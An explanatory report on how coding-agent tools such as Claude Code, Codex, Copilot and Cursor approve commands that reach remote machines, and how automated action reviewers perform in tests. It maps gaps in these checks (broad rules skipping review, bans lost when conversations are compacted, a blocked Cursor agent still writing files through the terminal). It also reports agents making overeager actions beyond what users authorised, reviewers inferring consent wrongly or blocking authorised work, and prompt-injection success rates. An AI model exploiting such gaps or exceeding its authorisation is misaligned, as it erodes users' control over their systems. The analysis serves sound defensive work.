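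Environment runners, such as `docker exec` for containers, run a command inside a prepared environment and create a similar problem. Claude Code doesn't strip the runner from a command before matching, so an allow rule for `npm test` won't approve `docker exec app npm test`. But `Bash(docker exec *)` would approve any command in any running container that the developer's Docker client can reach, though the container may restrict what the command can do.

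Anthropic recommends writing both the runner and the inner command into the rule, with a separate rule for each inner command. For Docker, `Bash(docker exec app npm test)` would cover one test command in the container named `app`. Like the exact SSH rule, it specifies both where the command runs and which command it is.

Claude Code is stricter with programs such as `watch`, which runs a command repeatedly. A broad rule such as `Bash(watch *)` can't approve them, so in Manual mode Claude Code still asks for approval unless the developer has saved the exact command. `ssh` also runs whatever command it receives, but Anthropic's examples of programs treated this way don't include it. In Yurukusa's example, a rule with asterisks approved an `ssh` command, which suggests Claude Code did not treat `ssh` like `watch` at the time.

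*safe-chains 0.187.0*, a third-party tool that approves safe shell commands for coding agents, is stricter. It notes that unrestricted `ssh` can execute arbitrary commands, and it automatically approves only a few uses, such as printing the program's version or testing whether a login works. None of these lets the agent run a command of its choice on the server.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules in auto mode, such as `Bash(*)`, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for running a package manager's scripts. `Bash(npm test)` stays in effect, although it also runs whatever script the project defines, so the distinction is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list ["will inevitably be incomplete"](Anthropic).

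Neither account mentions SSH rules. If `Bash(ssh *)` stays in effect, a matching command can run on any server without review by the user or the automated reviewer. A developer who uses auto mode should remove that rule unless they want that.

### Text and effect

All these rules compare text, but the same text can have different effects. `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines, and the effect of `ssh web1 uptime` depends on which machine `web1` refers to and which program that machine runs as `uptime`. Claude Code has special checks for some commands aimed at other machines, but an ordinary shell rule doesn't identify the script, the machine or the program.

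Commands with different text can also have the same effect. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A failed match matters more for a deny rule than for an allow rule, because the command may then run under a broader allow rule. When an allow rule fails to match in Manual mode, the developer usually gets an unnecessary prompt.

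Deny rules are still worth having, since they stop the ordinary forms of a command and take almost no effort to write. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's wording. On a remote host, the server has to provide the equivalent protection, for example through a login account that can read logs but can't change anything.

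## What happens when the agent reaches another machine

A developer can use a coding agent to work on a remote host in three ways. The agent can stay on the laptop and send commands through `ssh`. The harness, which checks permissions and carries out tool calls, can run on the remote host while the agent's window stays on the laptop. Or the developer can mount the remote files so that they appear in an ordinary folder on the laptop.

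The developer sees much the same thing each time, because the conversation and the prompts are on the laptop's screen. But the machine whose settings determine whether a prompt appears does change.

| | Commands sent over SSH | Engine on the remote host | Remote files mounted locally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the harness runs | Laptop | Remote host | Laptop |
| Where shell commands run | `ssh` on the laptop, the command it carries on the host | Remote host | Laptop, though they can change the remote files |
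| Whose permission settings apply | The laptop's | The host's, plus any policy the organisation sends | The laptop's |
| Where the prompt appears | Laptop | Laptop | Laptop |

### Commands sent over SSH

When an agent on a laptop runs `ssh web1 uptime`, the harness on the laptop checks that machine's permission rules and shows any approval prompt there. The server needs no agent software and receives an ordinary SSH login.

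Permission rules stored on the server therefore have no effect. A team might keep a Claude Code settings file in a repository on `web1`, with a deny rule against restarting services. No harness reads that file when a command arrives through `ssh`. The server's own controls, such as the limits on the login account, still apply.

### An engine on the remote host

In Claude Desktop, the developer chooses the agent's environment before sending the first message. The choices are the developer's own machine, a cloud session, an SSH connection or, on Windows, a Linux system running inside Windows. The developer chooses the permission mode separately, but the available modes can depend on the environment. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions approve file edits in advance and don't offer `bypassPermissions`.

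For an SSH session, Claude Desktop logs into the host, installs the engine in that account's home directory and starts it. Every file read, edit, shell command and git operation happens on the host. Permission prompts still appear in Claude Desktop, and the engine on the host waits for an answer. Anthropic describes these details for the edition of Claude Desktop that organisations connect to another company's model service.

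A remote session takes its settings from both machines. Most of the organisation's policy carries over to the host, including its rules on which tools need approval and which folders Claude may use. But the engine applies folder paths to the host's files. An entry for `~/Documents/Claude`, written with laptops in mind, would let remote sessions start only under that path in the server account's home directory. If the host has its own managed settings, they replace the policy from Claude Desktop, even if they contain only a notification script. An administrator can configure the host to combine the two.

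Claude Desktop checks whether the policy took effect by querying Claude Code on the host for the permission rules that apply, but a single matching rule is enough to pass. If the check fails, the developer sees a message and the session continues. Similarly, if the host lacks the software the sandbox needs, shell commands run outside the sandbox unless an administrator has set Claude Code not to start there.

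A saved approval in such a session presumably stays on the host too. Anthropic tells administrators to put notification scripts in the settings file in the SSH account's home directory, so the engine evidently reads its settings there. If several people share an account, such as `deploy`, one person's saved approval might apply to everyone's sessions.

The engine can also keep working after the developer's laptop goes to sleep or the developer quits the app. It runs until it finishes its current turn or reaches a permission prompt, unless the host ends a user's processes at logout. Approving all shell commands removes many of those prompts.

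Some sessions act on both the laptop and the remote host. Claude edits files and runs shell commands on the host, but an organisation can also give it tools through MCP servers, which are programs that connect to an agent through a shared protocol. Claude Desktop starts the organisation's managed local MCP servers on the laptop, where their tools read and write the laptop's files. A developer who assumes the whole session runs on the host could easily approve a change to the laptop by mistake.

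This edition of Claude Desktop keeps SSH sessions off until someone lists the permitted hosts, because starting a session sends the organisation's model credential to the host. The app looks up the host name in the laptop's SSH settings and checks it against the list, so a harmless-looking alias for an unlisted server doesn't pass.

The list governs only the connections that Claude Desktop makes. Anthropic says the list doesn't limit what the laptop can reach over SSH from a terminal, and it presumably doesn't limit an `ssh` command run by a local agent either. An engine on the host can also run `ssh`, and may reach machines that the laptop can't.

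A machine reached over SSH can be a safer place for an agent to work than the developer's own machine. Docker's *Connect Claude Desktop to a sandbox* explains how to connect Claude Desktop over SSH to an isolated environment, where the agent then works. Docker warns that the connection puts Anthropic credentials inside the sandbox, which weakens the isolation. Even so, a rule that treated every SSH host as dangerous would penalise developers who took this precaution.

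VS Code separates machines more clearly. It keeps remote approvals apart from local ones and ties "Always Allow" to the Agent Host where the developer chose it. New sessions use the sandbox configuration of the machine where the commands run.

This separation depends on the editor keeping track of which machine it is working on. Cursor, an editor based on VS Code, has had trouble with this. A reply in *Cursor3+Remote ssh extension+degraded performance bug*, a forum thread about a version from May 2026, describes a known class of bugs in which connection problems can switch a window's workspace from remote to local. Code that uses workspace or home-directory paths then looks for them on the local machine. Both machines can have folders with the same path, so a developer reading a prompt might not notice the switch.

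### Remote files mounted as a local folder

With mounted files, the harness and settings stay on the laptop, and shell commands run there too. If the agent runs `npm test` in a mounted folder, the tests run on the laptop, but running `rm app.log` in that folder deletes the file from the server.

Mounting a network share can also remove a prompt. By default, Claude Code asks before reading a file through a network path, such as `\\server\share\file`, which names another computer. Anthropic tells developers who want to avoid this prompt to map the share to a drive letter on Windows or mount it as a local folder on macOS or Linux. The file stays on the same server, but its path no longer names another computer.

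When a developer adds a directory, its files follow the same permission rules as the original working directory. A developer who adds a folder mounted from a production server while in `acceptEdits` mode has therefore probably approved edits and deletions on that server. Rules that match `ssh` commands wouldn't apply, because the agent can make these changes without running one.

### Does approving all shell commands also approve SSH?

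In Claude Code's Manual mode, a `Bash(*)` permission rule almost certainly covers commands run on another machine over SSH. Anthropic states that the rule matches all Bash commands. `ssh web1 uptime` is a Bash command, and the rule has no field for a host. Anthropic doesn't address SSH explicitly here, so it is worth checking what could still trigger a prompt.

An ask rule for `ssh` would prompt the user for approval before the command runs, and a deny rule would block it. Either way, the developer or the organisation must have thought of SSH beforehand and added the rule.

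A built-in exception for `ssh`, like the one for `watch`, would also produce one, but Anthropic documents none.

The sandbox is a better candidate, because it checks hosts separately from commands. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer has allowed Claude to fetch any web page, but Claude Code still prompts when a sandboxed `curl` command tries to download from a host that isn't on the sandbox's list. An SSH connection to an unlisted host might trigger the same prompt or fail. Either way, the developer would have to turn the sandbox on first.

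In auto mode, Claude Code suspends `Bash(*)` and leaves the command to the automated reviewer. If a sandboxed command lists the hosts it needs, Claude Code also sends it to the reviewer, even if a narrower allow rule matches. Anthropic's reason is that ["a rule approves the command, not its hosts"](Anthropic). In Manual mode without a sandbox, approving a command in effect approves every host it contacts, because no separate check covers the hosts.

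Some developers use broad rules because they expect the effects to stay local. The guide *Stop asking me* includes its author's working configuration, which allows `Bash(*)` and denies only three commands, all of which would erase the whole disk or the home directory. The author reasons that everything else is "recoverable, reviewable in git, or sandboxed to a development environment".

That may well be true on a laptop that can't reach anything important, but not on one with a key to a production server, because git on the laptop can't restore a database on another machine. The three deny rules probably wouldn't help there either, since they match only local `rm` commands.

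One approved `ssh` command can also change what later commands reach. *safe-chains 0.187.0*, the add-on that approves only a few uses of `ssh`, gives port forwarding as one reason for that limit. Port forwarding connects a port on the laptop to a service on or beyond the server. A later command addressed to `localhost` can then change a remote database, and a check for the word `ssh` would miss that command because its text names only the laptop.

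In VS Code, whether an approval covers commands on another machine depends on which approval the developer picked. In a Copilot session with manual permissions, Microsoft says that approving a prefix such as `npm run build` covers other arguments to that command but not unrelated commands. If the approved prefix were just `ssh`, the host name would be one of the arguments, so the approval would presumably cover every host. "Allow all" covers everything, including SSH.

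A VS Code rule that always requires approval for `ssh` would override a session approval. But in Copilot sessions, VS Code can approve a sandboxed command before checking these rules, so the sandbox's network limits would have to stop the connection. The rule probably also has no effect under "Allow all", which runs every tool call without confirmation.

| Tool and grant | Does it cover a command sent over SSH? | Reason |
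| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code in Manual mode, `Bash(*)` | Almost certainly | The rule matches every shell command |
| Claude Code in auto mode, `Bash(*)` | No | Claude Code suspends the rule, and the automated reviewer decides |
| Copilot CLI, `--allow-tool='shell'` | Yes | The option approves every shell command, whatever its destination |
| VS Code with Copilot, prefix `npm run build` | No | `ssh` is an unrelated command |
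| VS Code with Copilot, "Allow all" | Yes | All tool calls run without confirmation, though an enabled sandbox can still block the connection |
| Codex, default preset | No | Codex asks before using the internet or anything outside the workspace |
| Codex, "Full Access" | Yes | Codex uses the network without asking |

None of these answers depends on which server the command reaches. Codex's default preset comes closest to a limit based on location, but it only distinguishes the workspace from everything outside it, which includes both test and production servers.

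### When a change of place does bring a prompt

Claude Code does require new approval for some changes of location, and its Docker check is the closest it comes to a prompt for a new machine. Docker's client sends commands to a daemon, a background program that manages containers and can run on another computer. Claude Code runs read-only Docker commands without asking, but in Manual mode it prompts when a flag such as `-H` or `--context` selects a different daemon, so listing another machine's containers needs approval even though listing local ones doesn't.

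Anthropic gives no reason for this check. The reason may be that even a harmless query contacts another machine using the developer's credentials. The check looks for a flag in the command. If the developer had already switched Docker's default to another daemon, the command would contain no flag, and Claude Code would presumably run it.

A blanket approval such as `Bash(*)` may remove the Docker prompt. Read-only commands normally need no permission rule. Anthropic lists this prompt among the exceptions but doesn't say that it still appears once a blanket approval is in place.

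Anthropic says that an allow rule doesn't approve reads from network paths by Claude's file tools in advance, even if the rule covers the whole `Read` tool. Claude Code still prompts the user. A hook can't skip the prompt, and in auto mode the user decides instead of the automated reviewer. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the read. These protections apply from v2.1.292. The read runs without the prompt only in `bypassPermissions` mode, or in plan mode in a terminal session with bypass available.

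The documented reason is that just looking up such a path can contact the computer it names and, on Windows, send it the developer's credentials. An approval to read files doesn't address this risk, because the harm can happen before Claude reads anything. The same reasoning would support a prompt before an agent first logs into a server. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an SSH key login doesn't hand over the private key.

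Claude Code also asks for approval after some directory changes within one machine. It treats `cd` and many `git` commands as read-only, so each can run on its own without approval. But if a single command changes to a different directory and then runs `git` there, Claude Code prompts in Manual mode. Anthropic's reason is that Git can run scripts stored in the repository it is working on. The same `git status` that a developer runs in their own folder may therefore run a stranger's code in a stranger's folder.

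Anthropic comes closest here to stating the general problem, that a command that is safe in one place can be unsafe in another. The remedy covers only local folders. `ssh web1 'cd /srv/app && git status'` also changes directory and then runs git, but on a server, and Anthropic describes no equivalent check for it. Unless the developer had given a blanket approval, they would still get the ordinary prompt for an `ssh` command.

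In auto mode, Claude Code prompts the first time Claude uses its file tools to read outside the working directories. The developer can allow or refuse that one read, and Claude Code will prompt again next time. The developer can also allow all later reads outside the working directories, which stops the prompts, or block the file tools from making them. The block applies in every later session and permission mode until someone removes the setting.

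Claude Code asks when the agent first tries to read a file outside the working directories, but a lasting approval covers more than the folder that triggered the request. A developer who picks "keep allowing" for a file in a neighbouring project also approves reads from every other folder outside the working directories, except network paths. The prompt doesn't appear in background sessions, where nobody is watching.

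Developers get a more informative prompt when they change a session's main working directory with `/cd`, a command only the user can run. If the new folder is unfamiliar, Claude Code asks whether to trust it and lists the allow rules and scripts that the folder's settings would activate. After the move, that folder's project rules apply. Connecting to a server through `ssh` is a larger change, but there is no such review when an agent does it.

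Approvals also don't carry over to Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs shell commands through a separate tool, and Claude Code never applies a `Bash` allow rule to it. A deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool does carry over, so an organisation that bans shell commands in Claude Code also bans them in Cowork. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it is the safer arrangement, because losing an allow rule only adds a prompt, while losing a deny rule could let a banned command run. Anthropic's wording suggests that a narrower rule that denies only `ssh` commands doesn't carry over.

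### Users who see too many prompts

Some users have the opposite complaint, that their agent keeps asking about remote work they consider already approved. The evidence is a handful of forum posts and bug reports, which show that the problem occurs but not how common it is. Some of these reports describe plain software faults.

In *Remote SSH Workspace*, a report on a Cursor version from October 2025, a user describes opening a folder over SSH and asking the agent to edit something. Cursor reportedly treated the files in that folder as outside the workspace and asked for confirmation each time. Another user in the thread found it frustrating to accept every line.

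A later post in the same thread describes a different problem. That user's workspace was one repository, but the agent was editing a notebook in a separate folder, so the file really was outside the workspace. The user complained only that Cursor prompted for approval on every edit and offered no way to trust that one notebook, even for the session. A prompt on the first edit, with an option to remember the answer for that file, would have met the request.

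Other Cursor users ran into refusals instead of prompts. *Cursor Agent blocks file operations in system directories via Remote SSH* describes an agent that could edit files in the remote home directory but not in `/var/www`, where web servers often keep their sites. The agent could also edit part of the web server's configuration under `/etc`, so caution about system directories doesn't seem to explain the refusals. The user called the behaviour inconsistent, and it is hard to see what policy would produce it.

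*Remote SSH stopped editing files* shows how little such a block may achieve. Cursor's file tools refused to create or change most files on the remote host, but the agent could still create files with terminal commands. This is the agent's own account of its tests, given after the user asked it to diagnose the fault. If that account is accurate, the block stopped the edits that are easiest to review but still let the agent write files in a way that is harder to check.

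A user of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, reported repeated approval requests when working in a project folder mounted over SFTP, a way of transferring files through SSH. The user complained that the assistant treated files in a trusted workspace as outside it, and asked for a lasting "Always Allow" for reading and changing files in trusted remote folders. Claude Code's documented handling of mounted folders is closer to what this user wanted, but has the drawback of treating the server's files as local.

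In both this report and the first Cursor one, the user had already chosen the remote folder, but the tool apparently didn't treat that choice as approval. The blanket shell rule has the opposite problem, because the harness accepts a server that nobody has chosen. Either way, the harness hasn't recorded which machine and folder the developer meant.

In *How to properly manage SSH access for MacOS Codex with Sandbox*, a user asks how to give Codex permanent permission to use SSH keys and connect to a remote host. The user has the "Approve for me" option on, which is apparently Codex's automated review, and writes that most of the time they seem to have to tell the agent in the chat that it may connect outside the sandbox.

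"Full Access" would end those interruptions, but it would also lift the limits on every other host and on files outside the workspace. The user asked for much less, and a saved approval for one named host and account would probably have been enough.

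## How automated reviewers decide whether an earlier approval still applies

A saved rule matches the text of a command, so it gives the same result whatever the developer has asked for. An automated reviewer also reads part of the conversation, so it could allow `ssh web1 uptime` after a request to check `web1` and block the same command after a request to fix tests. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use such reviewers, but they send them different actions and different information.

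### Which actions auto mode sends for review

Anthropic calls the reviewer in auto mode the classifier. By default it is Claude Sonnet 5, although in many sessions a server now does the review as part of the ordinary model request. Each tool call goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the saved deny, ask and allow rules.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory.
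3. The reviewer allows or blocks everything else.

When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude usually receives only the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the developer instead. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action.

Some files and commands get extra protection. A write to `.bashrc`, which the shell runs at startup, goes to the reviewer even if an allow rule matches. When Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the developer's home directory, it prompts the developer in the terminal and denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

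Saved rules are checked first, so a command that matches one may never reach the reviewer. Anthropic says it suspends the broadest allow rules in auto mode for this reason, since they would let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the reviewer. Auto mode also suspends allow rules for starting further agents and, since Claude Code v2.1.236, for `Monitor`, a tool that runs its commands through the shell. In earlier versions, a rule allowing the whole `Monitor` tool let its commands run unreviewed.

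Narrow rules stay in force. If a developer saved `Bash(ssh web1 uptime)` in spring, the command still runs in autumn without anyone checking whether the current task involves `web1`. For a harmless command, that is probably what the developer wants. The reviewer only judges whether earlier consent still applies when no saved rule covers the command.

### What the reviewer reads

In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the contents of `CLAUDE.md` and Claude's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It does not receive the results of those calls, which keeps hostile instructions in a file or web page from reaching it directly. The original design also removes everything Claude writes to the user, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk the reviewer into a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier".

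When Anthropic added Claude's messages and the tool results to what the reviewer saw, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't judge consent without seeing their messages.

This design makes it harder to check where a name came from. If a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude submits a command naming job `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found that job in a query or made it up. Similarly, if Claude reads in a configuration file that `db-3` is a disposable test machine, the reviewer sees only a command addressed to `db-3`.

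Claude Code fills some of these gaps with checks of its own. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and shows the reviewer what would be lost. According to Anthropic, auto mode also checks whether the destination of a git push is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for one destination can leak information if sent to another. Auto mode can therefore base its decision on the destination as well as the command's text, which shell rules can't do.

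For other destinations, an organisation can supply the missing information. A hook can attach a note to a call's result, and the reviewer treats that note as information from the application. The organisation could presumably use such notes to tell the reviewer which servers are for production.

Claude can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent whose instructions Claude writes. Those instructions take the place of the user's message in the subagent's conversation, so whatever Claude delegates looks as if the user had authorised it. The reviewer therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. It also checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews the finished work.

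### What counts as inside

In auto mode, the reviewer trusts the working directory and the git remotes (the addresses the repository exchanges code with) that were configured when the session began. It treats everything else as external until someone lists it in the settings. If Claude adds a remote during the session or points an existing one elsewhere, the reviewer doesn't trust the new address, so Claude can't expand the trusted area by editing the repository's configuration.

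External does not mean forbidden. Claude can make read-only web requests and install the packages a project declares without any special approval. Anthropic publishes a long list of actions that the reviewer blocks by default, and several concern other machines:

- production deployments and migrations, such as changes to the structure of a live database
- interactive shells and port forwards into a sensitive remote target
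- changes to shared infrastructure, and writes to a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named
- connections to neighbouring containers or virtual machines that Claude didn't start
- logins to a cloud or cluster that explicitly use the machine's own identity

Administrators can adapt these defaults through the `autoMode.environment` setting. It can list trusted repositories, storage and services, and replace a general category such as "sensitive remote targets" with the names of particular machines. Listing a service as trusted approves sending data to it, but not deleting anything on it or handling its credentials. This grant is narrower than `Bash(ssh web1 *)`, which names one machine but allows every command on it.

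Suppose the developer asked for fixed tests, and the agent then requests `ssh prod-1 tail app.log`, which prints the end of a log file on a production server. The reviewer might reasonably allow or block this. According to Anthropic's summary, the reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the request or target unrecognised infrastructure, and this command arguably does both. But the detailed list mentions interactive shells and port forwards, and the command opens neither.

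Naming `prod-1` as a sensitive target would probably make a block more likely, though an ask rule for `ssh` would be more dependable.

Auto mode limits approvals by host most precisely when a command runs in the sandbox. The reviewer judges the command together with the list of hosts it needs. If the reviewer approves them, Claude Code opens those hosts for that command only. Approval to download a file from one host therefore doesn't let the next command reach that host without a new approval.

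### Consent and prohibitions in the conversation

A developer can also clear a block by typing a message that the reviewer treats as consent, but the wording has to be specific. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" does not clear a block on a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The developer also has to name the branch, because the branch is what makes the action dangerous. By the same reasoning, "you can restart things on the server" should count for less than "restart nginx on `web1`".

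An approval typed into the conversation normally covers one action. If Claude tries the same thing later, the reviewer blocks it again unless the developer made clear that the permission was ongoing. The developer can add routine patterns to a setting called `autoMode.allow`. A permission saved as a narrow allow rule lasts indefinitely and skips the reviewer.

Some blocks stay in place whatever the user says. Under Anthropic's rules, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

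If the developer writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks matching actions even where the default rules would allow them. The ban holds until the developer lifts it in a later message, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened.

Claude Code doesn't save these prohibitions as rules, so the reviewer finds them by rereading the conversation at every check. In a long session, Claude Code compacts the conversation, replacing older messages with a shorter version, and the message containing a prohibition can disappear. The reviewer then stops enforcing that prohibition, although the developer never withdrew it.

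Losing an approval this way only means that Claude has to ask again, but losing a ban can let the action through. In March 2026, the default rules blocked direct pushes to a repository's main branch. The current defaults allow pushes to any ordinary branch in the repository, including main, so a forgotten "don't push" may have been the only thing preventing one. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee. Writing the ban in `CLAUDE.md` should also help, since the reviewer receives that file's contents, but the outcome would still depend on the reviewer's judgement.

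One test suggests that auto mode gives the user's words a lot of weight. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, had an agent propose particular tool calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. The instruction to make each call was in the system prompt, the background text that the application gives the model. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's input instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

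A system based on user consent should mostly do that. It also means that when a developer pastes instructions from a website into the chat, those instructions probably carry as much authority as the developer's own requests.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex's automated reviewer checks only actions that the sandbox doesn't already allow. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps the same limits, and a second Codex agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the developer. These include commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders.

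By default, an `ssh` command goes to the reviewer whichever server it addresses. But if the developer has enabled network access inside the sandbox, the command might never cross the sandbox boundary, and the reviewer would not receive it. OpenAI similarly warns that rules allowing every command that starts with `python` or `curl` often erase the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard.

Codex gives its reviewer more information than Claude Code does. Besides the user's messages and the tool calls, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find the line in a configuration file that identifies `db-3` as a test machine. But it also reads any hostile text in the tool results and any argument the agent makes for its own request.

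After a denial, OpenAI lets the developer use `/approve` to pick the blocked action from a list. The approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The retry goes through the reviewer again, which is informed that the developer has overruled the denial but can still block the action if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of block.

*Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex, describes a reviewer that can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. As in auto mode, the difficult part is deciding what counts as sufficient authorisation.

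*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use of how rarely automated review interrupts users. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

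The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. This shows that the reviewer causes little friction, but not that its decisions were right, since users may have approved some requests without reading them.

The reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. In tests of prompt injection, where hostile text tries to take over the agent, it blocked 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering with data, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. In other tests, they found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

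### Anthropic's evaluation of March 2026

Anthropic published its first evaluation of auto mode in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three datasets:

| Dataset | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
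| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A 0.4% false positive rate means the reviewer blocks about 40 in every 10,000 harmless calls, and the agent usually has to retry once after each block. The 17% miss rate covers only overeager actions, of which the reviewer let through about one in six.

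The 17% estimate is rough because it rests on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The dataset also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes an action only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified that Claude was about to do something dangerous, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes waiting to be merged. The reviewer treated this as permission for a force push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that single approval as covering the new one.

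The table fits this explanation. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, so the other ten or so percentage points of the miss rate came from actions that the filter flagged and the second stage then cleared. Reasoning removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but it can also lead the reviewer to infer consent that the user never gave. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

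An unlimited shell approval makes the same mistake a rule, but a reviewer has the information to notice the difference and usually did. Anthropic now requires a message to name the specific danger, which directly addresses this error.

### Later figures from Anthropic

The later results are better, but they come from different tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the company had planted in a study with human testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weaker evidence about borderline cases of consent.

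Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode's reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

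Context about the surroundings seems to help a reviewer, though the fix also addressed known attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately hostile cases, not ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But prompt injections succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models with no permission checks. Nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves, so the test can show very little about what auto mode's reviewer adds.

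Auto-review had more attacks to block. Without it, in "Full Access" mode, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

Even with these results, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

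### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on the kind of request where consent is hardest to judge. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four tasks: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting unhealthy services and clearing old files from cloud storage. Every prompt makes the general aim clear, but the prompts differ in how explicitly they state the action, how exactly they identify the target, and whether the target is in a low-risk area, such as a development queue, or a high-risk one, such as a production queue.

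The prompts ranged from a request to cancel a job, identified by its full name, to a remark that some stale items could use attention. For every prompt, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. They then ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated tools and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model compared each action with the list of permitted targets. A person who checked 50 of the model's labels agreed with 44.

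| Actions | Unauthorised and allowed | Unauthorised and blocked | Authorised and allowed | Authorised and blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to the reviewer (160) | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| File edits that skipped review (93) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All (253) | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. That rate is partly a result of the test's design, which kept the state of each simulated system in a file inside the project, such as `jobs.json`. When Claude couldn't find the proper command, it edited the file instead, and auto mode approves edits to project files without review. On most real clusters, editing a local file wouldn't cancel a job.

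The gap matters where files in the project do control a running system, as they can in a folder mounted from a production server.

The first row is a fairer measure of the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%). Making it stricter across the board would therefore have been a poor remedy, because it was already blocking almost a third of the actions the user had authorised.

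The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so they say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The test also predates the current reviewer model and many of its rules. It still supports Anthropic's diagnosis that the reviewer has trouble telling what a vague request covers.

The reviewer's decisions did depend on where an action took place. Auto mode missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions in high-risk areas and 88.1% in low-risk ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Unnecessary blocks rose much more clearly, from 9.2% in low-risk areas to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The reviewer apparently blocked all actions near production more readily, without becoming much better at telling which ones the user had authorised.

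Auto mode only slightly raised the overall share of tasks that Claude completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. The exception was restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4% because the reviewer blocked unauthorised restarts in production.

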